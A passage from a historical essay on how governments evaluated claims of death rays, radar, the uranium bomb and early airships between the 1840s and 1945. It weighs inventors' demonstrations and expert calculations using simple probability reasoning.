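- If the engine stopped, the government would pay him £1,000 at once.
- He would then allow the government 14 days to consider terms for buying or developing the invention.

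Matthews refused, and on 27 May he flew from Croydon to Paris. As the plane took off, a Brighton solicitor who claimed a share of the invention ran after it across the aerodrome. A judge granted an interim injunction against Matthews the same day.

Leach faced the Commons again on 28 May and reported that Matthews had declined to demonstrate the ray under conditions that would satisfy either scientists or businessmen. Lieutenant-Commander Joseph Kenworthy, the MP who raised the £25,000, asked whether the government was quite certain that the ray had no value. Leach answered that the departments had not had a chance to test it properly, so its value "remains unexplored" (Hansard, 1924).

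Matthews gave a different account. He said he had agreed with Salmond to give Wimperis one demonstration, identical to one he had given a French firm, after which the ministry would say definitely whether it would negotiate. According to Matthews, the ministry then asked for three, one for each service, and after he had given them it asked for a further test and a fortnight's wait. He argued that accepting would have meant losing the French offer for only a chance of terms in London. He insisted that he had refused the time limits, not the test. He also told reporters that he faced bankruptcy and that £1,000 was absurd compared with what France would pay.

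The complaint would be fair if the French offer was real and about to lapse. Matthews said he would sign the French contract on the Friday of that week. A few days later he announced from Paris that a French company would exploit five of his inventions, but not the ray, which was still for sale and had attracted eight bids. According to other reports from Paris, the French government had already secured the ray. If Matthews's announcement was accurate, the deadline that had kept him from waiting a fortnight disappeared almost as soon as he landed. He then made a film about the ray, which no army ever used, and took it to the United States, where he turned down $25,000 to demonstrate the ray at a radio fair.

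### What the laboratory demonstration was worth

Leach told the Commons that his department's own people could readily reproduce every effect that Matthews had shown. An Air Ministry official told the press that its staff already had a ray capable of stopping an engine, and had also found that a screen around the magneto defeated it. A. J. Roberts, a former employee of Matthews, offered a less flattering explanation. He claimed that the ray was ordinary ultraviolet light and that he was performing the same tricks every night in a Copenhagen circus. (Roberts was promoting a death ray of his own, so his word is worth little more than Matthews's.)

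A demonstration is evidence only if a useful ray is more likely to produce it than a useless one. Suppose that one death-ray inventor in a thousand had something useful as a weapon, which is about the share of good ideas that the American examiners found in their mail. The others had tricks, mistakes or an effect that worked only across a room. The percentages below are guesses, but any plausible figures give a similar pattern. The odds that the ray is useful are:

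- before any demonstration: 1 to 999
- after Matthews stops his own engine in his own laboratory, which 95% of useful rays and 90% of useless ones could manage: about 1 to 946
- after he also stops a government engine, which 95% of useful rays but only 10% of useless ones could manage: about 1 to 100

The officials therefore learned almost nothing on 26 May, however impressive the demonstration looked. Success in the controlled test would have raised the odds of a useful weapon about ninefold, but such a weapon would still have been unlikely, because an effect that worked only across a room might also have passed. So £1,000 and two weeks to think was a sensible reward for success, but buying the ray outright would not have been. The next trial would have needed a screened engine and a much longer range.

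The test was also cheap, because the ministry would pay only if the engine stopped. On these figures that would happen about one time in ten, so the expected payment was around £100. The ministry would otherwise need only to spend an afternoon and lend an engine. The test easily satisfies the rule p × V > C, since it offered a chance at a defence against bombers.

Leach was also right not to treat the refusal as proof that the ray was worthless. If three in ten inventors with a useful ray would have refused such an offer, because of other commitments or a fear of being copied, and nine in ten inventors without one would have refused it, then Matthews's refusal lowers the odds that his ray was useful from 1:946 to about 1:2,800. The ray was already very unlikely to work and the refusal made it somewhat less likely, but nobody knew for certain that it was worthless.

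The US government later employed an engineer, Albert F. Murray, to examine death rays during the Second World War, and he decided in advance what a ray would have to do. According to Time's *Death Rays Deferred*, it had to burn a half-inch hole through a four-inch plank in five seconds, burn a live six-inch tree two miles away in three minutes, and kill small animals at 5,000 feet in three seconds. Murray considered anything weaker militarily worthless. Under these criteria, lighting a lamp did not count as progress, and an inventor could pass without explaining the device.

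### France, the newspapers and the cost of saying no

Several of the MPs who questioned Leach feared that Matthews would sell the ray abroad, and wanted Britain to secure it first. The risk of a rival getting the ray made a mistaken refusal more serious, but it did not make the ray any likelier to work. Reports of French interest were also weak evidence for the ray, because much of the information came from Matthews. A French purchase after a French test would have been stronger evidence. One MP, Tom Johnston, asked for a promise that no public money would go to a "blackmailing individual" who threatened to sell abroad.

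Press pressure works differently because a minister who refuses is blamed immediately, whether or not the weapon works. The Daily Mail argued that subordinates and technical experts would have kept Britain from adopting the tank, so responsible ministers should decide about the ray. Officials had indeed mishandled ideas for tanks, including de Mole's. But the newspaper's remedy would have taken the decision away from the only people in the government who could arrange a test. Lord Birkenhead, a former Lord Chancellor, wrote to The Times supporting the fullest scientific investigation before any public money was paid.

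A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *The Matthews Ray* (1924) credited the newspaper campaign with making the government take notice. The ministry's invitations since February suggest it had already noticed, though the campaign may have hurried both sides into the May meeting. Leach told MPs that the campaign had put the departments in a difficult position.

Publishing the offer proved the best answer. After the ministry disclosed that it had been inviting Matthews for three months, and that he had declined to try his ray on its engine, sympathy for him began "evaporating", according to a London dispatch of 28 May. That week The Spectator (1924) remarked that some newspapers had rather lost their heads. Ministers could now point to the offer of an engine test and £1,000 instead of defending a judgment about physics that they were not equipped to make.

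### Captain Warner, Giulio Ulivi and Nikola Tesla

Captain Samuel Warner had bargained with the British government in much the same way in the 1840s. He offered an "invisible shell" that he said would destroy any ship, and a secret long-range weapon. He wanted hundreds of thousands of pounds and would not explain his secrets until he was sure of the money. In July 1844 he blew up a barque, the John O'Gaunt, off Brighton in front of a large crowd. A supporter had supplied the ship, so someone could have put a charge aboard beforehand. Warner's friends in Parliament pressed the government for years to deal with him. The long-range weapon, apparently a balloon carrying bombs, failed when officers finally saw a trial.

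Giulio Ulivi, an Italian engineer, claimed in 1913 and 1914 that he could set off explosives at a distance with invisible rays. Charges did explode at his demonstrations in France and Italy, but it mattered who had prepared them, because a slow chemical fuse inside a bomb would produce the same explosion at about the right moment. Nobody has shown that Ulivi ever set off a charge that government staff had made and sealed themselves.

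Nikola Tesla was a far more credible claimant, since his inventions underlay the world's electrical supply. On his 78th birthday, in July 1934, he announced a particle beam that he said would bring down 10,000 aeroplanes 250 miles away, according to PBS. He called the force behind it "teleforce". *Scores of Death Ray Inventions Still Await First Demonstrations* (1934), a newspaper article from that week preserved by Tesla Universe, reviewed the known rays, currents and particles and found no practical way to build such a weapon. The writer still would not rule it out, because Tesla's early predictions had come true and he would not disclose the facts behind this one.

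Tesla approached several buyers, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr., who was unconvinced. Between 1936 and 1938 he wrote to British officials offering to disclose the method for a fee, and in 1940 he told Americans that a plant costing no more than $2 million could be ready in about three months. The Soviet Union paid $25,000, according to a Soviet report translated by Tank Archives (2013). Tesla Universe's *Nikola Tesla FBI Files* describe an exchange in 1935 in which Tesla answered Soviet engineers' questions about his proposal through Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. He had told the Soviet representative that the calculations were complete and the device should work, but that he could not test it without a subsidy. The representative recommended the purchase as a gamble, in the hope that "we can do something big".

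Distillations' *The Undying Appeal of Nikola Tesla's "Death Ray"* dates the Soviet payment to Tesla to 1939, but the correspondence makes the mid-1930s more likely. The $25,000 was worth about £5,000 at the time, five times what the Air Ministry had offered Matthews to stop an engine, and it bought papers rather than a demonstration. The Soviet engineers did at least ask questions. A better contract would have released the money in stages as Tesla built a small working part, since he claimed that only the lack of a subsidy prevented a test.

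When Tesla died in January 1943, the US government asked John G. Trump, a high-voltage physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to read his papers. Trump spent two days on them, judged them "speculative, philosophical, and promotional", and found no workable method for a ray. Tesla had described a box in a hotel vault as a $10,000 prototype that would explode if anyone opened it wrongly. Trump opened it and found an ordinary instrument for measuring electrical resistance.

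### Which warning signs deserved attention

A warning sign is useful only if false claimants show it more often than true ones. The strongest sign in these cases was an inventor's refusal to be tested under conditions set by others. A ray that stops one motorcycle engine should stop another, so an inventor with a working ray would have less reason to refuse a test on the government's engine than a fraud, whom the test would expose.

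Deadlines were weaker evidence of a false claim, because genuine buyers also set them. But a deadline can help an inventor whose claim is false by leaving no time for a check that would fail. Officials can also find out whether a deadline was real by waiting to see what happens when it passes.

Secrecy about the method was the weakest of these signs on its own. The Wright brothers were at least as secretive, and their machine flew. But when the method is secret, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment or check the calculations, so a controlled test matters most in these cases. If an inventor refuses both to disclose the method and to allow a controlled test, the government has only his word.

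An inventor's background was a poor guide to whether his proposal had merit. Birkenhead thought an unknown amateur about as likely to make an epoch-making discovery as a child of five to beat a chess champion. He was partly right on average, because most amateurs' ideas were bad. But de Mole was a draughtsman with a good design for a tank, while Tesla, one of the most famous engineers alive, had a box of old laboratory equipment. Arthur Coxhead, a self-taught man of 70, believed that the ray he had built at a disused mansion in Berkshire had caused a storm over Dover, according to Papers Past's *New Magic Ray*. His claim about the storm was an excellent reason to send him away, but his age and schooling were not. When a test takes only an afternoon, a board does not need to judge the inventor's character or education.

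But a genuine inventor also has good reason to keep quiet. Buyers cannot judge what a secret is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Matthews had particular reason to worry because the Air Ministry was working on a similar ray, which made it a competitor as well as a customer. Even if he had tested his ray without explaining how it worked, officials near the beam could have measured it, and a success would have shown the ministry's own researchers that such a ray was possible.

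The offer of May 1924 met most of this objection, because it required no account of the method. Officials might still have learned something by standing near the beam, but Matthews had already taken that risk when he ran the ray in front of three services on 26 May. Changing the engine would have prevented tricks with it and revealed nothing more about the ray.

Some secret inventions can be judged only by an examiner who sees how they work, and in 1942 the US government found a way to arrange this. A Mr Roberts of New Castle, Delaware, had refused for years to disclose his death ray unless the government first committed to buying it. Columbia University Libraries' *Death Ray?* (2010) describes the compromise, a tentative contract under which Roberts would disclose the ray to an engineer, a physicist and an army officer. His attorney chose the engineer, the radio pioneer Edwin Armstrong,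 who signed a promise of silence. Roberts was in prison at the time. Witnesses swore that the ray had brought down ducks in flight without leaving a mark on them, and an army major went to New Castle to inspect the site. The board's verdict is missing from Armstrong's papers, but the last letter there suggests that the board decided against Roberts.

### Japan spends money on a ray

Japan's army became interested in death rays without an inventor to bargain with. In 1930, prompted by a newspaper story about a German "electric wave" weapon, its researchers studied the idea and concluded that no available equipment could supply the energy. According to Airminded's *A Japanese death ray?* (2010), which collects historians' findings, they changed their minds because magnetrons, vacuum tubes that generate short radio waves, became much more powerful during the 1930s. Around 1939 the army put thirty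 technicians to work on a microwave weapon at its Noborito laboratory. Reopening the question was reasonable, since the army had dropped the ray for lack of power and power was now increasing. Reports of Tesla's beam had also reached the Japanese press, but they provided no evidence that such a weapon would work.

The effort grew during the war. A laboratory of 6,600 square metres for high-power magnetrons opened at Shimada in May 1943, according to Tohoku University, and the physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, a future Nobel laureate, took part. The researchers wanted 500 kilowatts of continuous power, though even that would probably have been too little to bring down an aircraft. The radar historian Raymond Watson writes that they reached 100 kilowatts, but this figure may be too high. The US Army Air Forces' *A Short Survey of Japanese Radar* (1945), which American analysts based largely on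 interviews in Japan, reports that the navy reached only 10 kilowatts at the same wavelength in 1944.

In October 1945, General MacArthur's research officers announced that after five years the Japanese ray could kill a rabbit at 33 yards in ten minutes, according to the Southland Times' *Japanese "Death" Ray* (1945). This fits the evidence better than the historian Richard Overy's figure of a rabbit killed in five minutes at 1,000 yards, which Holman could not find support for in the report that Overy cites. If the beam spread out evenly, the longer range would have needed about 900 times the power, so the two figures can hardly describe the same apparatus.

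Nobody seems to have worked out what the ray cost. Overy calls it a considerable diversion of resources, while Holman replies that some research always leads nowhere and that the Allies had failed projects of their own. But Japan had few people to spare. The American analysts judged that it had too few skilled radar scientists and split them between an army and a navy that barely spoke to each other. Some of the work on powerful tubes might have helped radar, but the benefit was probably small because radar needed short, intense pulses and the death ray needed continuous power.

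The ray was no more effective against aeroplanes than against rabbits. It stopped only unshielded engines at short range, and British Air Ministry staff had already found in 1924 that a screen around the magneto would block their own ray.

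## Calculation from known physics: radar in 1935 and the uranium bomb in 1940

Ten years after Major Wimperis stood in the path of Grindell Matthews's ray, inventors were still offering death rays to the Air Ministry. The ministry had promised £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, and nobody had won the money, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. In October 1934 Wimperis, now the ministry's director of scientific research, had lunch with the physiologist A. V. Hill, a Nobel laureate who had led research on anti-aircraft gunnery in the First World War, and asked him whether a death ray was feasible. Hill advised him to have the radio staff of the National Physical Laboratory calculate how much power a death ray would need, as Van der Kloot recounts in *AV Hill and the Death Ray*. The ministry could do this without any inventor's consent, and the result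 would apply to many inventors' proposals.

Wimperis badly needed something that might stop a bomber. In the air exercises of 1934, well over half the bombers sent against London reached their targets unopposed, although the defenders knew the routes and targets in advance, according to Penley in *Early Radar History*. The army was experimenting with huge concrete mirrors that picked up the sound of engines, but these would have given only about four minutes' warning of a fast aircraft. When Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran the air force's research, came to a demonstration, a passing milk cart ruined it. Wimperis's assistant, A. P. Rowe, then collected the ministry's files on air defence and found 53. He warned that Britain would probably lose any war that began in the next ten years unless science produced a new method, according to Chaston (1997) in *Gentlemanly professionals within the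 Civil Service*.

### The power a death ray would need

On 18 January 1935 Wimperis put the question to Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station near Slough. Watson-Watt gave the arithmetic to Arnold Wilkins, a young physicist on his staff. Wilkins had to find the radio power that would give a pilot a fever. In the version that Radar Pages prints, the pilot is 75 kg of water with one square metre facing the beam, 600 metres away, and the ray must warm him by 2 °C in ten minutes. The steps are:

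- Heat needed: 75 kg × 4,186 joules per kg per degree × 2 degrees = about 628,000 joules.
- Power that must reach the pilot: 628,000 joules ÷ 600 seconds = about 1,050 watts.
- Area over which the power spreads at 600 metres, if the transmitter radiates equally in all directions: 4π × 600² = about 4.5 million square metres.
- Power the transmitter must send out: 1,050 × 4.5 million = about 4.7 billion watts, or 4.7 gigawatts.
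- With an aerial that concentrates the power about 160 times towards the target: about 30 million watts.

Even with a good aerial, the death ray needed about 3,000 times the 10,000 watts radiated by the BBC's powerful short-wave transmitter at Daventry. This estimate favoured the ray because it assumed that the pilot would absorb all the radiation that hit him. In a metal aircraft, the airframe would have shielded both him and the engine.

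The surviving accounts disagree about the inputs. Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, also gives about 5 gigawatts, but adds that elaborate aerials might have cut this to hundreds of kilowatts. That would require concentrating the power by a factor of more than ten thousand, so 30 megawatts is easier to believe. Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins* describes the task as heating eight pints of water, roughly the volume of a man's blood, from 98 °F to 105 °F at a distance of 5 km and a height of 1 km, but gives no time. With the other version's ten minutes and one square metre, the power needed is about 40 gigawatts, radiated in all directions. No reasonable change to the inputs would remove a shortfall this large.

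The calculation assumed that the beam would be much wider than the pilot, which later engineers showed need not be true. The pilot needs to receive only about a kilowatt, and the rest of the 4.7 gigawatts misses him. A beam that put all its power on one square metre would therefore need a transmitter of only about a kilowatt. Nobody in 1935 could focus radio waves nearly that tightly, so Wilkins's answer was right for any ray that could have been built then. Lasers, first built in 1960, can be focused that tightly, and armed forces now use them against drones.

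### The same sums and an echo

Watson-Watt's reply to the ministry ended with an offer to supply figures on the "less unpromising" problem of detecting aircraft by radio. He later said that this had occurred to him while he was drafting the reply. But Wilkins remembered that Watson-Watt, disappointed by the death-ray result, had asked how else they could help, and that he himself had then recalled a Post Office report about aircraft disturbing radio reception. Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision* identifies it as Report No 233, "Interference by Aeroplanes". Lown and Mitchell (2011), in *Arnold Wilkins*, give Wilkins much of the credit that reference books give Watson-Watt. For anyone judging the proposal, the report mattered more than who deserved the credit, because engineers with no interest in air defence had already noticed the effect and complained about it.

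Wilkins treated the bomber as an aerial. A metal wing 25 metres across responds strongly to radio waves 50 metres long. The wave drives a current along the wing, and the current sends out a much weaker wave of its own. Austin reconstructs the figures for a bomber 6 km up and 6 km away, which puts it about 8.5 km from the transmitter in a straight line:

- Each ampere in the transmitting aerial produces about 14 thousandths of a volt per metre at the aircraft.
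- That drives about 1.5 thousandths of an ampere along the wings.
- The wings send back about 15 millionths of a volt per metre to the ground.
- Broadcasting stations used about 15 amperes, so the echo would be about 0.2 thousandths of a volt per metre, or about 0.1 after a generous allowance for losses.

Ordinary receivers could pick that up. Watson-Watt worried that they had "a factor of ten wrong, but even that would not be fatal". Both calculations were rough, but neither had to be exact, because one showed that a death ray was thousands of times out of reach and the other showed that detection was possible by a wide margin.

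Other people could have done the second calculation, and some probably did. Watson-Watt (1945) wrote in *British Radar in WW2* that quite a number had thought of detecting aircraft by radio, but that all of them, as far as he could judge, had rejected it as impracticable. Only about one part in a billion billion of the transmitted energy came back as an echo, and he thought almost anyone applying ordinary engineering standards would have turned down so inefficient a system. Fear of the bomber had raised V in the rule p × V > C.

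### The trial at Daventry

Wimperis had also persuaded the ministry to appoint a small committee of outside scientists, under Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College in London, to survey air defence. The committee received a draft of Watson-Watt's memorandum on detection on 12 February 1935. It covered the strength of the echo and explained how to find an aircraft's distance by sending short pulses and timing their return, a method his station already used to measure the height of the electrified layers in the upper atmosphere. Watson-Watt also used the memorandum to promote his station, writing that its experience of the technique was unique and that the work could succeed only by drawing on that experience.

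On 15 February Wimperis asked Dowding for £10,000 and said that he and Tizard were confident enough in Watson-Watt to skip a preliminary test. Dowding wanted a demonstration anyway. He was surely right, since a test needed only a bomber for a morning, a van of equipment and a BBC transmitter that was already broadcasting.

On 26 February a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the Daventry beam at about 2,000 metres. Some 10 km from the transmitter, Wilkins and Watson-Watt had set up two aerials 5 metres apart and connected them so that the signal arriving directly from Daventry cancelled itself out. A signal reflected from the aircraft would arrive at a different angle, escape the cancellation and move the trace on a cathode-ray screen. On the first run the pilot was too far east and nothing appeared, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British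 radar* (2015). On the next two runs the trace beat rhythmically, and the observers estimated that they had followed the aircraft for about eight miles. (Glueckstein (2022) has the bomber twenty miles out, but RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1935* also gives eight.)

This was hardly a controlled test. Watson-Watt chose the site and the apparatus, Rowe was the only outside witness, and the bomber trailed a long aerial, which may have strengthened the echo. Watson-Watt had also told Dowding beforehand that a success would count and a failure would mean nothing, because so much could go wrong with improvised equipment. This was largely fair, since a success would be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that the equipment had an even chance of showing detection if it was feasible, and that otherwise the trace had one chance in fifty of swinging in step with the aircraft.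 With these invented figures, a success multiplies the odds in favour of detection by 25, and a failure cuts them roughly in half. Judged in the same way, Matthews's demonstration with his own engine raised the odds by about 5%.

A better test came by accident on 24 July, so nobody could have staged the result. Watson-Watt's team, by then working on the Suffolk coast, was tracking a single aircraft out to 34 miles when unexpected echoes appeared. From the trace alone, the observers concluded that three aircraft were flying together and that one had left the others. The pilot of the target aircraft had seen the three himself and confirmed this when he landed.

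The government paid in stages. The Treasury released £12,300 in April, according to Bawdsey Radar's *On This Day* (2025), on the strength of a morning's flying that the calculation had justified. The team increased its radar's range from 17 miles in June to 80 miles in December, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. That month the Treasury set aside £1 million, according to Bournemouth University's *Work at Bawdsey Manor*. By Good Friday 1939 a chain of 20 stations was operating along the south and east coasts. Neither the calculation nor the flying could have shown that a working system would take four years.

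### Tizard, Lindemann and the order of work

Tizard's committee, which could only advise, consisted of Tizard, Hill, Wimperis and the physicist Patrick Blackett, with Rowe as secretary. None of its members had specialised in radio. The committee also needed a success, because Winston Churchill, then a critic of the government from its own benches, and his friend Frederick Lindemann, professor of physics at Oxford, were lobbying to replace it with a stronger body outside the Air Ministry. Chaston argues that the Daventry result rescued the committee. Its members were poor judges of that result because their position depended on it being favourable, which was another good reason for Dowding to insist on a trial.

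Lindemann joined the committee in July 1935 because Churchill had made this a condition of sitting on the ministerial body above it. He wanted more work on detecting aircraft by their heat and on scattering small mines on wires and parachutes in the path of bombers. In October he argued against radio detection because an enemy could jam it. Chaston describes the quarrel as a dispute over which work should come first, whereas the novelist C. P. Snow, in a set of lectures, told the popular story that Lindemann nearly stopped radar. Glueckstein notes that by February 1936 Lindemann was calling himself "an enthusiastic believer" in Watson-Watt's work. His worry about jamming was reasonable, since jamming helped German battleships escape up the English Channel in February 1942.

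Wilkins's figures showed that radio detection should succeed, but the committee could not use them to rank it against heat detection or mines because they did not cover those proposals. To get evidence on both, the committee funded heat-detection experiments in Lindemann's laboratory, kept a physicist on them full-time even after poor early results, and approved a reduced programme on mines in December 1935. Lindemann thought this too little and too slow, and complained to Churchill, who attacked the committee in writing. *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee* quotes Tizard telling Lindemann that "the only effect of your actions is to retard progress". Hill and Blackett resigned in July 1936, and the air minister re-formed the committee with the radio physicist Edward Appleton in Lindemann's place.

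Lindemann and Churchill had reason to complain about delay, but they blamed the wrong people. The committee had asked for frequent exercises to test how fighters would use the new warnings, but the minister struck the request from the official conclusions. Rowe complained privately in June 1936 that nobody had held a full-scale trial of the air defence system. Experiments that Tizard encouraged at the Biggin Hill fighter station convinced him that radar could bring fighters to a mass raid by day but not to scattered bombers at night. He therefore pressed for radar sets small enough to fit in fighters.

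### A bomb that nobody could test cheaply

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham University, began thinking about uranium partly because security rules kept them off the university's secret radar work. Physicists already knew that a uranium nucleus releases energy when it splits, and that one splitting might set off others. Earlier estimates suggested that a bomb of ordinary uranium would need tons of it, which no aircraft could carry. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, might be enough. They wrote a technical memorandum on this and a second one in plain language for officials. In the second, they warned that Germany might be working on the same weapon, and that Britain might not want to use a bomb that was bound to kill many civilians.

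Officials could not ask for a demonstration first, as Dowding had with radar. A bomber and a borrowed transmitter had shown the radar effect in a morning, but uranium below the necessary amount does not explode, and nobody had separated more than a trace of uranium-235. A demonstration would have required building a factory and then the bomb itself. The memorandum reached Tizard, who in 1939 had put the odds against a uranium bomb at 100,000 to one. He passed it to a small group of physicists under George Thomson, later known by the code name MAUD.

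The MAUD Committee could not yet test a bomb, so it checked the assumptions behind Frisch and Peierls's calculation. They had guessed how readily uranium-235 nuclei would split, so James Chadwick's laboratory in Liverpool measured it. They had also assumed that uranium-235 could be separated in quantity. The method they suggested did not work with uranium, so Franz Simon's group in Oxford worked out another and, with help from industry, estimated the cost of a plant. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practicable. It would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, more than ten times what Frisch and Peierls had suggested, but an aircraft could still carry it. Their conclusion therefore held despite a tenfold error, as Watson-Watt had said his own would.

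The committee was much less accurate about money and time. It estimated that the separation plant would cost about £5 million and thought that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Blackett, by then a member, dissented, doubting that Britain could do it so quickly and wanting to consult the Americans. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion, or some £500 million, and exploded its first bomb in July 1945, though that money also paid for plutonium and several rival methods of separation. The physics was accurate enough to act on two years before anyone had a usable estimate of the cost.

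If the committee had estimated that the bomb would cost £500 million and be ready in 1945, the British government might well have refused. Instead Lindemann, now Lord Cherwell, who later wrongly doubted the German long-range rocket, advised Churchill in August 1941 to go ahead. He put the chance of success within two years between one in three and even, and added that it would be unforgivable to let Germany get there first. This rival argument was better founded than it had been for Matthews's ray, because German physicists had discovered that uranium splits and could do the same calculation.

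The US government's uranium committee had been moving slowly, and its chairman had locked the early MAUD papers in his safe. Mark Oliphant, the Birmingham professor who had sent the original memorandum to Tizard, flew to the United States that summer and pressed American physicists to act. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, described the British findings to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt told Bush to speed up the research and find out what production would cost, but to build nothing without his approval. An American scientific committee rechecked the calculation and reached the same conclusion in November.

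### The German army's answer

The German army had been paying for uranium research since 1939. Early in 1942 its ordnance office reviewed the work and estimated the amount needed for a bomb at between 10 and 100 kilograms, a range that included the British figure. The army nevertheless gave up control of the project because it did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later recalled offering more money than they could say how to spend. When Speer asked again about dates, they told him to expect nothing for three or four years. Germany kept a small research programme and built no separation plants.

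Britain and Germany therefore had similar estimates of the material needed for a bomb but reached opposite decisions, mainly because they differed on when one could be ready. The MAUD Committee's date was too early, and the German date was about right. The Americans, with much more money and factories safe from bombing, tested their first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The German army's refusal was sound given what it knew in 1942.

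It is unclear how well the army's physicists understood the weapon. When Heisenberg, then a prisoner in England, heard the news of Hiroshima in August 1945, he told his colleagues that such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. He corrected himself within days, and historians still disagree about whether he had ever done the calculation properly before. A correct figure would not have changed the army's decision, because the factory would still have taken years to build.

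## Expert committees: airships in Germany and Britain, 1894 to 1918

Watson-Watt and the MAUD Committee could be wrong by a factor of ten and still reach the right answer. An airship designer in the 1890s had almost no room for error, because the frame had to be light enough to fly and strong enough not to break. Nobody could yet calculate the forces on such a frame accurately enough, so the German and British governments asked groups of experts for their judgement.

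A rigid airship has a skeleton of girders covered in fabric, with separate bags of hydrogen inside. Most earlier airships were non-rigid. They had a single long gas bag that kept its shape by internal pressure, with a car slung underneath. A long bag can buckle, and the crew must release gas as it expands during the climb, which leaves less for the descent. The girders of a rigid ship hold the shape and carry the load, so the bags can start partly full and swell as the ship climbs. Designers could therefore build much larger ships, which was attractive because doubling every dimension multiplies the lift by eight but the surface that drags through the air by only four. A large enough ship could carry engines, fuel and cargo over long distances when no aeroplane could yet leave the ground.

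Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin, a cavalry general from the kingdom of Württemberg, had been thinking about airships since 1874. In 1887 he warned his king that Germany was falling behind France, whose non-rigid airship La France had flown a short circuit in 1884. He began serious work after the army pushed him out in 1890. Engineers told him that a rigid ship strong enough to hold together would be too heavy to rise. In June 1891 he asked the Prussian chief of staff to send an expert, but gave up the next day when he found that he had badly underestimated the drag along the ship's sides. He resumed work after hearing of an engine that weighed only 5.5 kg per horsepower. Dooley, in *The Development of Material-Adapted Structural Form*, bases this account largely on a biography by Zeppelin's later colleague Hugo Eckener, and adds that the news about the engine was wrong.

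### The Prussian commission

Zeppelin's rank and war record got him a hearing that most inventors would not have had. On 10 March 1894 a commission met to review his design for an "airship train", a powered front section about 117 metres long with two shorter cargo sections coupled behind it. The Reich chancellor later described the commission's members to the Kaiser as authorities on engineering and ballooning (Otto-Lilienthal-Museum, *Brief vom Reichskanzler an den Kaiser und König*, 1900). The most important was Heinrich Müller-Breslau, a professor in Berlin and one of Germany's leading structural engineers.

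The commission changed its mind within a few months. In March, with Zeppelin present, it called his plans "worthy of notice" and advised the War Ministry to secure the invention for Germany. Members criticised the arrangements for landing and anchoring, and Müller-Breslau doubted that the frame could resist sideways forces, but he thought strengthening it would not be a serious problem. In June the commission recommended the minimum funds needed to move from experiments to construction. On 14 July it met without Zeppelin and unanimously rejected the design. Müller-Breslau had by then reported that the frame needed reinforcement "far exceeding the present buoyancy capacity".

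The June and July meetings, which Dooley dates to 1895, more likely took place in 1894, with further reviews over the winter, because the chancellor wrote that the war minister had reported the design's grave defects to the Kaiser on 25 March 1895. The Kaiser then agreed that the ministry should drop the project and pay Zeppelin 6,000 marks for his trouble. The ministry added that airships cost too much for what they could do, and that it would consider them only after they had proved themselves in civil transport.

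Zeppelin replied that the faults existed only if one ignored the inflated gas bags, which would stiffen the metal frame. Eckener later argued that the experts had also overestimated wind pressure, and Dooley accepts that Müller-Breslau was wrong. Fuhrmann (2014), in *Ernst Meier*, a history of an airship hangar designer, writes instead that Müller-Breslau checked the design and substantially improved it. Neither version comes from a neutral party, since Eckener spent his career in Zeppelin's company and Fuhrmann's source is an article by Müller-Breslau.

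Nobody ever built Zeppelin's proposed airship train. His first airship, LZ 1, had a single redesigned hull 128 metres long and flew for about 20 minutes on 2 July 1900. Its flat girders were too weak, and the hull bent in the air. The crew controlled its pitch by sliding a lead weight along the ship. Zeppelin's next designer replaced both the weight and the girders. Müller-Breslau was therefore right to worry about the frame, even in a later and simpler design, but he was wrong if he meant that no frame could be both strong and light enough.

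The engines were another good reason for the commission to doubt the design. Zeppelin had estimated in 1891 that he needed 80 horsepower. Soon afterwards he was planning to use an engine that weighed 75 kg per horsepower, so 80 horsepower would have weighed six tonnes. The gas in the front section of the train could lift about ten and a half tonnes, including the frame. LZ 1 flew with about 30 horsepower and reached 8 metres per second, according to the list of German airships in Stahl's *Rigid Airships*, compiled soon after the war. At that speed it could not have moved forward against a fresh breeze.

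Refusing to build the train was therefore sound, but refusing any further test is harder to defend. The dispute about the gas bags was narrow, and the ministry could have settled it by building one section of the frame, inflating a bag inside it and hanging weights on it. The 6,000 marks Zeppelin received as consolation might have paid for much of this test. On this point the commission's June recommendation was better than its July verdict.

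The verdict also affected a later design. By early 1900 Zeppelin's company had spent most of its 800,000 marks and finished LZ 1. It asked the Kaiser for 50,000 marks, about £2,500, to insure the engineers and mechanics who would fly in it. The chancellor advised against the grant, citing the findings of 1894 and 1895 and the danger to the crew. He saw no reason to think a new review would be more favourable, and thought one pointless when only the flight trials remained. But the earlier findings were about the train, and LZ 1 was a different ship, ready to be tested for about a sixteenth of what it had cost to build. The refusal did the state no harm, because Zeppelin flew anyway and officials could watch.

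### David Schwarz's metal airship

Meanwhile, Prussia took up a worse design by David Schwarz, a timber merchant and self-taught engineer from what is now Croatia. His airship had an aluminium frame covered with riveted aluminium sheet a fifth of a millimetre thick. This skin was meant to hold the hydrogen directly, without gasbags. The Austro-Hungarian war ministry turned him down. In 1892 the Russian war ministry agreed to let him build in St Petersburg at his own expense, and Carl Berg, a German aluminium manufacturer, supplied the metal and most of the money.

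A Russian engineer named Kowanko objected that Schwarz had provided no internal air bag to allow for the gas expanding as the airship climbed. A climb of 100 metres lowers the outside air pressure by about 1.2%, so a sealed hull would have to withstand an outward push of about 120 kg on every square metre. Schwarz dismissed the objection. The riveted skin also leaked, and so did the bags he used to fill it. When his crew finally pumped hydrogen straight into the hull and went to lunch, the metal began to buckle inwards, probably because the gas had cooled, and the ship never left the ground.

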